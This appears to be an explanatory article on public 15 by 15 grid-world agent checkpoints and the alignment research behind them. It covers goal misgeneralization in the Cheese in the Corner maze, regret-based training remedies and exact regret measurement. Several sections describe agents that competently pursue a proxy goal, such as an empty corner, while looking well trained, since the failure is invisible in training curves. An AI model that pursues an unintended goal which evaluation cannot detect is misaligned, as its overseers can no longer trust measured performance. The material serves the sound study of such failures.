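# Small grid-world checkpoints in alignment research: their use as testbeds and for debugging

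## What are the 15 by 15 checkpoints?

A grid world is a simulated environment made of square cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, train small neural networks in grid worlds because the training takes little compute and failures are easy to see on a small map. During training they save copies of the network's weights, and each copy is called a checkpoint. Anyone with the matching code can load a checkpoint and watch how the agent behaved at that stage.

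One such set of checkpoints comes from agents trained on a 15 by 15 grid. It is public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where *JAXGMG checkpoints*, by the user davidquarel, describes it in a few lines. The username matches the name of David Quarel, a researcher at Timaeus, a non-profit that works on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability. Singular learning theory is a mathematical account of when learning favours simple solutions over complex ones, and developmental interpretability studies how a network's behaviour and internal structure form during training.

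The few lines don't answer most questions about the agents. Two papers and a code library, all connected to the repository, answer some of them, but most of these answers are inferences.

### The maze

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each action, the environment changes and sometimes returns a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's network so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. In the maze called Cheese in the Corner, the agent is a mouse. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the maze's full rules.

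The mouse starts somewhere in a 13 by 13 maze that contains one piece of cheese. It can try to move up, left, down or right, but it stays where it is if a wall or the edge of the grid blocks it. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one attempt at one maze. If the mouse has not reached the cheese after 128 steps, it gets no reward.

At every step, the network receives the whole maze as three stacked grids of zeros and ones, one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. Each grid measures 15 by 15, including a one-cell-thick border of wall. The policy is the network's mapping from this observation to a probability for each of the four moves.

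Training aims for a high return, which is the total reward in an episode with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, so a mouse that needs $d$ moves to reach the cheese gets a return of $\gamma^{d-1}$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999, which gives the mouse only a small incentive to hurry. A ten-move trip gives a return of about 0.991, and a 24-move trip between opposite corners of an empty maze gives about 0.977.

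A level is one arrangement of walls, cheese and starting cell, and a program generates levels at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote two generators for this maze. The corner generator always puts the cheese in the top-left corner, makes each remaining cell a wall with probability 25%, and places the mouse on a free cell. The random generator places walls at the same rate but can put the cheese on any free cell. Neither generator checks that a path to the cheese exists, so no policy can solve every level.

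There are two generators because corner levels are ambiguous. When the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse that heads for the corner and a mouse that heads for the cheese earn the same reward. Only levels with the cheese somewhere else can distinguish the two. The paper calls a level in which heading for the corner reduces the reward a distinguishing level. Alpha is the share of training levels that come from the random generator. An alpha of 0.1 means one level in ten, and an alpha of 0.00003 (3e-5 in the file names) means three in a hundred thousand.

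### What the repository notes state

For the 15 by 15 agents, davidquarel gives the path pattern `checkpoints/dr-*/7168`, where the asterisk stands for the value of alpha. For example, `dr-3eneg5` means alpha = 3e-5, with "neg" in place of the minus sign. The only other remark on the set is "Not much known, but useful for debugging," with no mention of which code the agents were useful for debugging.

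The same page now has a notice at the top headed "OBSOLETE". According to the notice, the models came from "Matt's original training code", when the group was still "getting to grips with the setup". The checkpoints are now "no longer useful", it says, and the group has since written its own training loop in PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

The two verdicts are compatible. A checkpoint is a file of numbers that works only in a network with the same layers in the same arrangement, and an old agent is most convenient for checking code while that code is still in use. The notice also covers everything in the repository, including runs with much fuller documentation, so it is not a finding that the 15 by 15 agents in particular were defective.

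The entry's omissions matter more to anyone who wants to use the checkpoints. It gives no seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), wall layout, discount factor, list of alpha values or test result. Timaeus later documented its runs much better. Its *jaxgmg2_3phase_fast_tight*, for instance, lists seeds, discount rates and even the runs that failed.

The repository credits its models to *jaxgmg*, a code library of grid worlds for studying goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations. The library's level generators and environments run in JAX, a Python package that compiles numerical code to run fast on graphics processors. The library offers six environments and five ways to lay out a maze. Its developers call it a pre-1.0 research codebase in which not everything is finished, tested or documented. They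 also note that its training program so far runs only in Cheese in the Corner, so the 15 by 15 agents were probably trained in that maze, although their entry doesn't name it.

The same repository holds two sets of runs on a 13 by 13 grid. For the first, davidquarel reproduces the training script, which loops over nine values of alpha: 1, 0.33, 0.1, 0.033, 0.01, 0.0033, 0.001, 0.00033 and 0.0001. Each run lasts 200 million steps, saves a checkpoint every 64 training cycles and keeps them all. This set uses block mazes, in which each cell independently becomes a wall with a fixed probability, so a maze can have open patches, loops and sealed-off pockets. The second set repeats the runs in tree mazes, which have no loops and therefore only one route between any two cells.

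The entry for these sweeps also defines a second setting, theta, which mixes two reward functions:

reward = theta × (proxy goal) + (1 − theta) × (true goal)

The true goal is reaching the cheese and the proxy goal is reaching the corner. Every run in the sweeps has theta at 0, so the training program rewarded these agents only for reaching the cheese. If one of them runs to an empty corner, a faulty reward is not the explanation. The script sets no seed and runs each alpha only once per layout, which is a weakness because nobody can separate the effect of alpha from chance.

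### Are these the agents from the 2025 paper?

The 15 by 15 checkpoints seem related to the agents in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments. No source confirms this, and the only evidence is that several small details match.

The "dr" in "dr-3eneg5" probably stands for domain randomization, and the whole name for a run of that method at alpha 3e-5, which would be a natural label in a folder of runs by different methods. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the abbreviation DR for domain randomization, the standard method among the three they compare. It draws a fresh batch of levels from one fixed distribution in every cycle. The other two methods keep a store of levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return, and train on those more often.

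The alpha value of 3e-5 also fits, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied alpha from 1e-5 to 1e-1, while the 13 by 13 sweeps go no lower than 1e-4. "Matt" is probably Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, joint first author of the 2025 paper, who later wrote a paper with Quarel and others at Timaeus.

Grid size is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because people count the border differently. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified Cheese in the Corner as a 13 by 13 grid, counting the border, which leaves 11 by 11 cells for the mouse. If davidquarel counted the same way, "15x15" means a 13 by 13 maze plus its border, which is the size in the 2025 paper, and the "13x13" sweeps used smaller mazes. If "15x15" excludes the border, the sizes don't match. The first reading is more likely, because Quarel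 co-wrote the 2026 paper.

The 15 by 15 agents therefore probably came from the same code and method as the paper's baseline, but the number at the end of the path is evidence against their being the same models.

### The network

Abdel Sadek and colleagues took their network design from IMPALA, a reinforcement learning system that Espeholt and colleagues published in 2018. Elliott and colleagues, who reuse the design, specify the larger of IMPALA's two versions, which has 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the grid and records where each local pattern occurs, such as a wall to the left of a gap. Later layers apply more filters to those records, so they can respond to patterns that span more of the maze.

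In the original system, the output of these layers goes into an LSTM, which carries memory from one step to the next. The maze agents instead have a feed-forward layer, which computes its output from the current observation alone. Removing the memory loses little, since every observation shows all the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and a shortest path depends on nothing else. It also makes the agent easier to inspect, because the same observation always produces the same four probabilities, whatever happened before.

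The entry for the 15 by 15 set doesn't specify an architecture, but the group used an IMPALA-style design both before and after it rewrote its code. A settings file that Timaeus saved from a test run in March 2026 lists the model type as "impala" and includes version numbers for both PyTorch and JAX. It is therefore sensible to try an IMPALA-style network first when loading a 15 by 15 checkpoint, though this architecture is an assumption until the weights fit.

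### How long did the agents train?

The path ends in 7168, which is probably the number of training cycles. davidquarel explains that in the 13 by 13 sweeps, folder 128 holds the agent after 128 cycles, the second checkpoint in a run that saves every 64, and 7,168 is also a multiple of 64. The total amount of training is uncertain because the repository contains only an estimate of cycle length, about 512 environment steps per cycle and about 32,000 per checkpoint, followed by a question mark.

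Abdel Sadek and colleagues list a very different figure among their training settings. In each cycle they run 256 copies of the environment side by side for 128 steps, which yields 32,768 steps of experience. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then goes through that experience five times in four portions, making 20 small changes to the weights, and it limits how far the policy can shift in the process. After that the next cycle begins with new levels. The two figures for cycle length lead to very different histories:

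| | 512 steps a cycle | 32,768 steps a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Steps by cycle 7,168 | 3.7 million | 234.9 million |
| Cycles in a 200-million-step run | 390,625 | 6,104 |
| Checkpoints from that run, one every 64 cycles | about 6,100 | about 95 |
| Folder number of its last checkpoint | about 390,600 | about 6,080 |

The paper's figure of 32,768 steps per cycle is much more plausible than the repository's estimate of 512. Since 512 times 64 is exactly 32,768, the most likely explanation is that someone remembered "32k", mistook it for the number of steps between two checkpoints, and divided by 64. The storage required also makes the lower figure less plausible. At 512 steps per cycle, the eighteen sweep runs would have left about 110,000 saved networks in total, compared with about 1,700 at the paper's figure.

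This is still not proof, because the sweep script does not set the number of parallel environments or the rollout length. The program's defaults therefore applied, and they may have differed from the paper's settings. The folder numbers would settle the question for the sweeps, since a finished run should end near 6,080 in one case and near 390,600 in the other. They would be only indirect evidence about the 15 by 15 set, which came from an earlier stage of the work.

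If the larger figure is correct, these are less likely to be the paper's own agents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in Cheese in the Corner for 200 million steps, which takes 6,104 cycles. A checkpoint from cycle 7,168 must come from a longer run or one with different settings.

The answer also affects what an agent like `dr-3eneg5` could have learned. Suppose each parallel copy of the environment gets one new level per cycle. With 256 copies, the agent has seen about 1.8 million levels by cycle 7,168, and at an alpha of 3e-5 roughly 55 of them came from the random generator. If a cycle had only 512 steps, in rollouts of 128, there would be four copies and fewer than 29,000 levels, and the expected number with randomly placed cheese would be just under one. In that case, the agent may never have met a level in which the corner was the wrong place to go.

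## How can an agent rewarded correctly learn the wrong goal?

Rewards shape an agent's behaviour only in the levels it meets during training. If two goals call for the same moves in nearly all of those levels, the agent earns about the same reward for pursuing either one, and may learn either. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner will run skilfully through the maze to an empty corner when the cheese is elsewhere. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the mouse has kept its abilities but uses them for the wrong goal.

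### How this differs from incompetence

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between incompetence and a misgeneralized goal with one agent that failed in both ways. The agent moved through a simulated 3D world and earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner bot visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is incompetence. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered past the obstacles to follow it and kept losing points, even though it could observe its past rewards.

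The agent that competently followed the wrong partner did worse than an agent that does nothing or moves at random. It ended with a reward well below zero, while the other two usually end with 0 or 1 in this world.

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent's behaviour fits some other goal and a little extra tuning would make the agent good at the intended task. They don't require the network to represent a goal internally, so "the mouse wants the corner" is shorthand for a pattern in the mouse's behaviour.

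In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish agents from "devices" by calculating which better explains an observed path, and they try this on a 20 by 20 grid. An agent has some cell as its goal and tends to take the shortest way there, while a device follows a fixed rule based only on what kind of cell lies directly ahead. The better explanation is the one that makes the path more probable.

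The calculated probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, compared with about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorised route. Langosco and colleagues generated all these paths with hand-written rules, so the results show that the definition separates the two failures, but not that trained networks behave in either way. They note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

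### What happens when the cheese moves

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the idea for the corner maze to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who in 2019 proposed a navigation task to produce this failure on purpose. In his example, a green arrow marks the end of every training maze, and the agent is then put in a larger maze where the arrow is somewhere other than the end. If the agent gets lost, it has failed to learn navigation, but an agent that competently reaches the arrow and ignores the end has learned to navigate to the wrong goal.

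Langosco and colleagues carried out the first experiments of this kind with trained networks. They modified games from Procgen, a suite of simple video games in which a program generates each level, and trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In their maze game, the agent was a mouse, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner. The agents behaved consistently across several training seeds.

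Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on levels where the cheese appeared at random within a region around the corner. They varied the region's size from 1 to 16, which is probably the side length of a square in cells. With a larger region, a mouse that runs to the exact corner often misses the cheese during training. Performance on mazes with the cheese anywhere improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. A plausible explanation is that a mouse can do well by heading for the right part of the maze first and looking for cheese only when it gets there. Interpretability researchers later studied this mixture of aims in one of these networks.

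A wrong goal can also be a feature of an object, such as its colour. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour more than the shape.

In a game with keys and chests, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

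Their experiment with CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps to a coin, is a warning about how to diagnose such agents. During training, the coin was always against a wall at the right end of the level, and the trained agent ran right regardless of where the coin was. The network has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values.

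The critic's value estimates suggested that the agent would stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. A checkpoint's value estimates can therefore suggest a different goal than its moves do, so it is safer to test the goal by moving the cheese and watching where the mouse goes.

### Why the training curve doesn't show it

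Langosco and colleagues trained their maze agents only on levels with the cheese in the region around the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what happens when only a few training levels expose the wrong goal, and they begin by defining such levels exactly.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. For a chosen threshold C, a level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the maximum.

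The words "at least one" matter when walls cut the mouse off from the corner but not from the cheese. No policy can reach the corner, so all policies are equally good at the proxy goal, including those that avoid the cheese, and the level counts as distinguishing. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns zero and the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimate that the cheese is out of reach in about 7% of levels from the random generator and about 18% of corner levels, because walls seal off a corner more easily. The true share of distinguishing levels is therefore a little below alpha.

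Their first theorem applies when returns lie between 0 and 1. Real training never finds the exact best policy, so they assume that it finds one whose average return is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. They prove that if alpha is at most $\varepsilon$, at least one policy within that margin pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, meaning the situations the agent meets after training. If a share $\beta$ of deployment levels is C-distinguishing, this policy loses more than $\beta C$ of true return there.

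The proof constructs the policy. Take a mouse that heads for the corner in every level. On the non-distinguishing levels, a share of $1-\alpha$ of the training levels, it does as well as the best policy, by definition. On the rest it earns at least 0 where the best policy earns at most 1, so it loses at most 1 on a share alpha of the levels:

$$V(\text{corner-seeker}) \;\ge\; V(\text{best}) - \alpha$$

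Since $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the corner-seeker is close enough to optimal for training to stop there. After training, distinguishing levels are common, and the corner-seeker loses more than C on each.

For an agent like `dr-3eneg5`, alpha is 0.00003, so a mouse that ignored the cheese would lose at most 0.00003 of average return. With a discount factor of 0.999, one wasted step reduces the return by about 0.001, so an otherwise perfect cheese-seeker that wasted one step in every 33 levels would lose as much.

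Nobody could see a loss of this size in a training curve. If a cycle contains 256 new levels, only about one cycle in 130 includes any level from the random generator. The mouse can't reach the cheese in about 18% of corner levels, so returns are mostly close to 1 or exactly 0, and the average over 256 levels has a standard error of about 0.024, which is 800 times the loss. Reducing the standard error to the size of the loss, 0.00003, would require averaging over some 160 million levels, about a hundred times as many as a 200-million-step run contains.

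The theorem shows that a corner-seeker can pass for a well-trained agent. It doesn't predict that training will produce one, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't model which of several nearly equal policies a network tends to learn. Finding out whether it does takes experiments. The theorem also doesn't describe how behaviour changes during training, which Elliott and colleagues examine in their 2026 paper on stages of learning in the same maze.

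### How many distinguishing levels are enough?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds, at values of alpha from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. They repeated each run in Cheese in the Corner with eight seeds. They then tested every agent on 256 levels from the generator of distinguishing levels.

| Environment | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal | Alpha at which domain randomization succeeds |
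|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top-left corner | cheese on any free cell | reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | cheese and dish on the same cell | cheese and dish placed separately | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | collect keys as well as chests | about 10% |

The 10% in Cheese in the Corner is remarkably high. At an alpha of 1%, two or three levels in every 256 come from the random generator, and a mouse that ignores the cheese can lose up to 0.01 of average return, as much as it would lose by wasting ten steps in every level. Agents trained with domain randomization still did not collect that reward. Theorem 1 alone would not predict this, unless training stops much further from the optimum than the smooth training curves suggest.

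Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two further measurements to rule out the possibility that the agents scored low on the test levels because they couldn't cope with unfamiliar mazes. On ordinary corner levels, the agents scored well at every alpha. On the distinguishing levels, the researchers also scored the agents by the proxy goal, which they had never used in training. The proxy return was high where the true return was low, which showed that the agents could still navigate and were going to the corner.

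The thresholds differ so much between environments that none is a general rule. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In Cheese on a Dish, the threshold depends on how the observation presents the dish. The standard version encodes the dish's position in six input grids and the cheese's in only one, which makes the dish easier to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used one grid for each, even domain randomization became fairly robust at small values of alpha. Adding more dish grids made domain randomization much more likely to fail. The threshold therefore depends on how easily the network learns each goal from its input, as well as how often the goals conflict.

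More training helps a little. In three-seed experiments in Cheese on a Dish, agents trained by domain randomization at an alpha of 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past 200 million steps. At lower values of alpha, training for 1.5 billion steps brought diminishing returns.

Shah and colleagues trained agents in another grid world, where apples earn reward, monsters reduce it, and shields protect against monsters but earn nothing. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always around and shields are useful. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left it with fewer apples. In training, it had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, but it failed to learn the difference, and collecting shields had worked well enough. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which include stretches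 without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

### A map of where the mouse succeeds

An average over 256 levels doesn't show which cheese positions lead to low returns. For Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested the final agent from the first of the eight seeds, for each method and each alpha, in 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the cheese's position. They ran each version for 512 steps and coloured each cell by the average return the mouse earned with the cheese there.

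As alpha rises, the mouse succeeds in a larger part of the maze, and the methods that concentrate on high-regret levels enlarge that part further. Even some of the better agents do badly at isolated positions, although they cope with most of the maze.

On such a map, high returns along the route to the corner are no evidence that the mouse is looking for cheese, because a mouse that runs to the corner will collect any cheese on its way. Only the cells off that route can show whether it is. Each map also covers a single maze and a single seed, so the position of a blind spot may be an accident of that run.

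Anyone with working code can make the same map for a 15 by 15 checkpoint. If `dr-3eneg5` does come from domain randomization in Cheese in the Corner, its alpha is more than 3,000 times smaller than the share at which that method succeeded, so the mouse should run to an empty corner in most mazes. It helps to record whether the mouse reached the cheese and whether it reached the corner for each cheese position. If it often reaches neither in mazes where it could, the mouse is incompetent or the checkpoint was loaded incorrectly, and its behavior isn't evidence about its goal.

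### Training where regret is highest

If distinguishing levels are too rare to matter, an obvious remedy is to find them and train on them more. The difficulty is that designers may not know the proxy goal, and so may not know which levels to look for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret to find them. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the best achievable expected return minus the return that the policy is expected to get:

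$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A mouse that runs to the corner and stays there has zero regret in levels where the cheese is in the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere, ten moves away and off the mouse's route, the best possible return is about 0.991 and the mouse gets nothing, so its regret is about 0.991. A program that searches for levels with high regret, which researchers call the adversary in this setting, will therefore select levels with cheese outside the corner, without needing a description of the corner as a proxy goal.

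The training objective is then minimax expected regret, which means choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on this objective is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels.

Because the policy sees the whole level, one policy could in principle be optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst mixture of levels, and therefore on any mixture it meets in deployment. This bound does not depend on alpha, so under this objective it no longer matters how rare the distinguishing levels are. If the adversary finds only nearly the worst levels, the guarantee weakens by the amount the adversary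 falls short. It can weaken further if the agent sees only part of the level.

The adversary needs to choose mazes by high regret rather than low return. An adversary that looks for the lowest return will choose mazes where the cheese is out of reach, so no policy can earn anything and the agent learns nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, such mazes filled about 80% of the adversary's store at most values of alpha, and the resulting agents did badly even on ordinary corner levels. A regret-based adversary discards unsolvable mazes because they have zero regret.

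Practical methods only approximate this adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two, and both keep a store of 4,096 levels.

In about two-thirds of its cycles, prioritized level replay (PLR) generates new levels from the ordinary mixture, runs the agent on them without training to estimate regret, and stores the levels with the highest estimates. In the remaining cycles, it trains the agent on stored levels. A single maze with stray cheese can therefore be replayed many times, as long as the agent keeps failing in it.

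After each training cycle, ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) also makes twelve small random changes to the levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting cell, and keeps the edited levels if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments the edits never moved the cheese, so they could turn one maze with cheese outside the corner into many similar ones, but could never turn a corner level into a distinguishing level.

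Both methods also need an estimate of the best achievable return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the exact value, which a graph algorithm computes from the maze, with a practical substitute, the highest return the agent has achieved so far in that level.

In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization failed at an alpha of 1%, while every combination of method and estimate prevented misgeneralization, and some also did so at lower values. ACCEL with exact values was robust in all three environments at every positive alpha tested. PLR with the practical substitute was the weakest combination overall, and every method failed below some alpha. This fits how the stores work, since PLR can repeat a distinguishing level only after the ordinary generator has produced one, which seldom happens at the lowest alphas. Extra training didn't close the gap for domain randomization. In Cheese on a Dish,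 its agents were still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based agents were after 200 million.

The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. The distinguishing levels contain only three chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return in them by luck. Its best recorded return may then be no better than its usual one, and the estimated regret will be close to zero even if a good policy could do far better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility was a disadvantage here, because an adversary that can edit levels can follow a misleading estimate further than PLR can. The misleading estimate is the remedy's most serious practical weakness outside small grids, because nobody can compute the best return exactly there.

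One of the two assumptions that the method also depends on is that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them. With alpha at zero, neither PLR nor standard ACCEL has any such level to find. ACCEL did succeed at zero when its edits could place the cheese anywhere, but then the edits supplied the levels that the generator had left out. Regret doesn't help a designer who can't simulate the relevant situations. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as an agent that asks an expert when it notices that its situation is unfamiliar.

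The other assumption is that the reward is correct in those rare levels. This holds automatically in Cheese in the Corner, where the program rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese wherever it is. It is harder to satisfy with Langosco and colleagues' yellow line. A designer who has only thought about yellow lines hasn't decided whether a red line or a yellow gem should count. Until someone decides, a level with those two objects has no correct reward to train on, so regret can't be measured there.

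## What can be measured exactly on a small grid?

On a small grid without inner walls, researchers can calculate both parts of the regret, the best achievable return and the agent's own, because a computer can go through every situation the agent could face. Outside small grids, they usually have to estimate both.

### Counting every state

An open 13 by 13 grid has 11 × 11 = 121 free cells inside its border. The positions of the mouse and the cheese fully describe a state, so there are 121 × 120 = 14,520 states. An open 15 by 15 grid has 169 free cells and 169 × 168 = 28,392 states. Running the network once on each state gives the whole policy as a table with four probabilities per state, or 58,080 numbers for the smaller grid and 113,568 for the larger.

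The table is complete only if the network's output depends on the current grid alone. Timaeus trained one older set of agents "with previous action", which presumably means the network also received its last move as an input. The table for such an agent would need up to five times as many entries, because each grid could follow any of the four moves or start an episode.

The policy table is enough to calculate the exact expected return $v(s)$ from any state $s$:

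$$v(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\times\begin{cases}1 & \text{if move } a \text{ reaches the cheese}\\ \gamma\, v(s_a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of move $a$, and $s_a$ is the state it leads to. Because episodes have a step limit, the calculation starts with no steps left, where the return is zero, and applies the equation once per step up to the limit. Averaging $v$ over the starting states, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the policy's expected return.

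The best achievable return is even easier to find. Without inner walls, the length of the shortest path is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance, and the best return follows from it. With a discount factor of 0.98 on the smaller grid, the best average return is 0.836 when the cheese is in the corner, about ten moves away on average, and 0.882 when it is on a random cell, about seven moves away. The resulting regret has no sampling error. This calculation would show a loss of 0.00003, and the cheese positions that cause it, even though a loss that small would be invisible in the training curve of an agent like `dr-3eneg5`.

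A complete count is impossible when the walls vary. On a 15 by 15 grid, each placement of the mouse and the cheese leaves 167 other cells that may or may not be walls, which allows $2^{167}$, or about $10^{50}$, layouts.

Exact calculation is still possible for one maze at a time. If a quarter of the cells are walls, a maze has about 127 free cells and 16,000 placements of mouse and cheese. The equation for $v$ works as before and a shortest-path search finds the best return, so the regret in that maze is exact. An average over many mazes is still an estimate, but its only error comes from the choice of mazes, since the calculation already covers all the random moves the mouse might make.

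The 15 by 15 checkpoints can be tested either way, but an open grid may be a poor choice for them. davidquarel doesn't specify the checkpoints' wall layout. If they trained in mazes where each cell had a 25% chance of being a wall, the chance that a given maze had no inner walls was about $10^{-21}$. Exact results from an open grid would then describe how the checkpoints behave in a very unfamiliar layout.

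### Training on the open grid

Elliott and colleagues used a fully countable grid to ask whether a reinforcement learning agent moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. They first published the paper in January 2026, and the figures here come from the November 2026 revision.

Their version of Cheese in the Corner is the open 13 by 13 grid. They varied alpha between 0.4 and 0.7 in the main experiments, so a large share of the training levels had randomly placed cheese. They also set the discount factor to 0.97, 0.98 or 0.99, so delay reduces the return far more than at the 0.999 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used. At 0.98, the return is 0.834 for a ten-move trip and 0.681 for a twenty-move trip.

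Elliott and colleagues trained the agents with REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. After a batch of episodes, it makes each action more probable in proportion to the discounted reward that followed it. Most implementations first subtract a baseline, such as a critic's estimate of the expected reward, so that an action becomes more probable only when the result is better than expected. Elliott and colleagues used no baseline and removed the critic from the network. An episode in which the mouse never reaches the cheese therefore contributes nothing to the update, and a successful episode makes every move in it more probable, including moves that didn't help the mouse reach the cheese.

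Each update used 9,600 episodes of up to 64 steps. A full run took 5 billion steps, or 8,138 updates, in about three hours on a single consumer graphics card.

The policy changed in jumps. It stayed nearly the same for long periods, which Elliott and colleagues call phases, and then changed quickly. They describe four policies that follow the random movement at the start of training:

- **Drifting (phase 1):** the mouse moves up or left with equal probability in every state, even when a wall blocks the move.
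- **Corner-seeking (phase 2a):** the mouse takes a shortest path to the top-left corner and ignores the cheese.
- **Collecting (phase 2b):** the mouse takes a shortest path to the corner and goes through the cheese if one of those paths contains it.
- **Cheese-seeking (phase 3):** the mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is.

Collecting is easy to mistake for cheese-seeking. A mouse that collects moves only up and left, but it chooses its route to reach any cheese that is above it, to its left, or both. If the mouse and cheese are placed at random, it can reach the cheese in 4,235 of the 14,520 states, or 29%. It would get a perfect score on a test that only puts the cheese between the mouse and the top-left corner.

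### Detecting a phase

Because the whole policy is a table, Elliott and colleagues could detect phases automatically by defining each one by the probabilities it requires. Drifting is a single table in which every row gives up and left a probability of one half each. The other phases allow many tables because there are usually several shortest paths. Collecting, for example, requires zero probability for down and right everywhere, for left when the mouse is directly below the cheese, and for up when the mouse is directly to the right of the cheese.

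A checkpoint counts as being in a phase if the distance between its probabilities and those in the closest table that meets the phase's requirements is less than 0.15 of the largest possible distance. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities.

The cutoff is 0.15 because that is below the distance between drifting and collecting, so the test can separate the two. With a cutoff above 0.16, the test detects collecting too early, and with one below 0.05, it finds no phases. Lowering the cutoff from 0.15 to 0.085 makes the measured interval between drifting and collecting up to 43% longer, while the interval between collecting and cheese-seeking changes by no more than 25%. The order of the phases is therefore more reliable than the exact time of the first transition.

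### When the policy changes

The main experiment covered twelve combinations of alpha and discount factor, with 14 or 15 seeds for each. All agents began drifting early, whatever the settings, but their later behavior depended on both alpha and the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, agents trained with an alpha of 0.6 or 0.7 went straight from drifting to cheese-seeking without ever collecting. At 0.98 and an alpha of 0.7, some but not all agents skipped collecting.

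Elliott and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the number of updates before the change from drifting to collecting:

$$\text{updates} \approx -180 + 688\,\alpha + 15.1\,h, \qquad h=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The effective horizon $h$ is roughly how many steps ahead a reward still matters. It is 50 at a discount factor of 0.98 and 100 at 0.99. The formula fits with an error of at most 9.1%. At an alpha of 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, it gives about 990 updates, or 9.5 million episodes.

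The effect of the discount factor makes sense, because drifting wastes steps against the walls, and this waste reduces the return less when later rewards keep more of their value. The agent then has less to gain by changing. The effect of alpha is harder to explain. Elliott and colleagues say that a larger alpha gives the agent more reason to stop drifting, but in their fit the agent drifts about 200 updates longer at an alpha of 0.7 than at 0.4.

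### The local learning coefficient

Regret measures how well a policy does, but it doesn't measure how complex the policy is. For complexity, Elliott and colleagues use the local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda$, which depends on how easily small changes to the weights spoil the policy. Consider all the settings of the weights near a checkpoint, and keep only those whose regret is higher than the checkpoint's by less than a small amount $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of the remaining region shrinks too, roughly as

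$$\text{volume}(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

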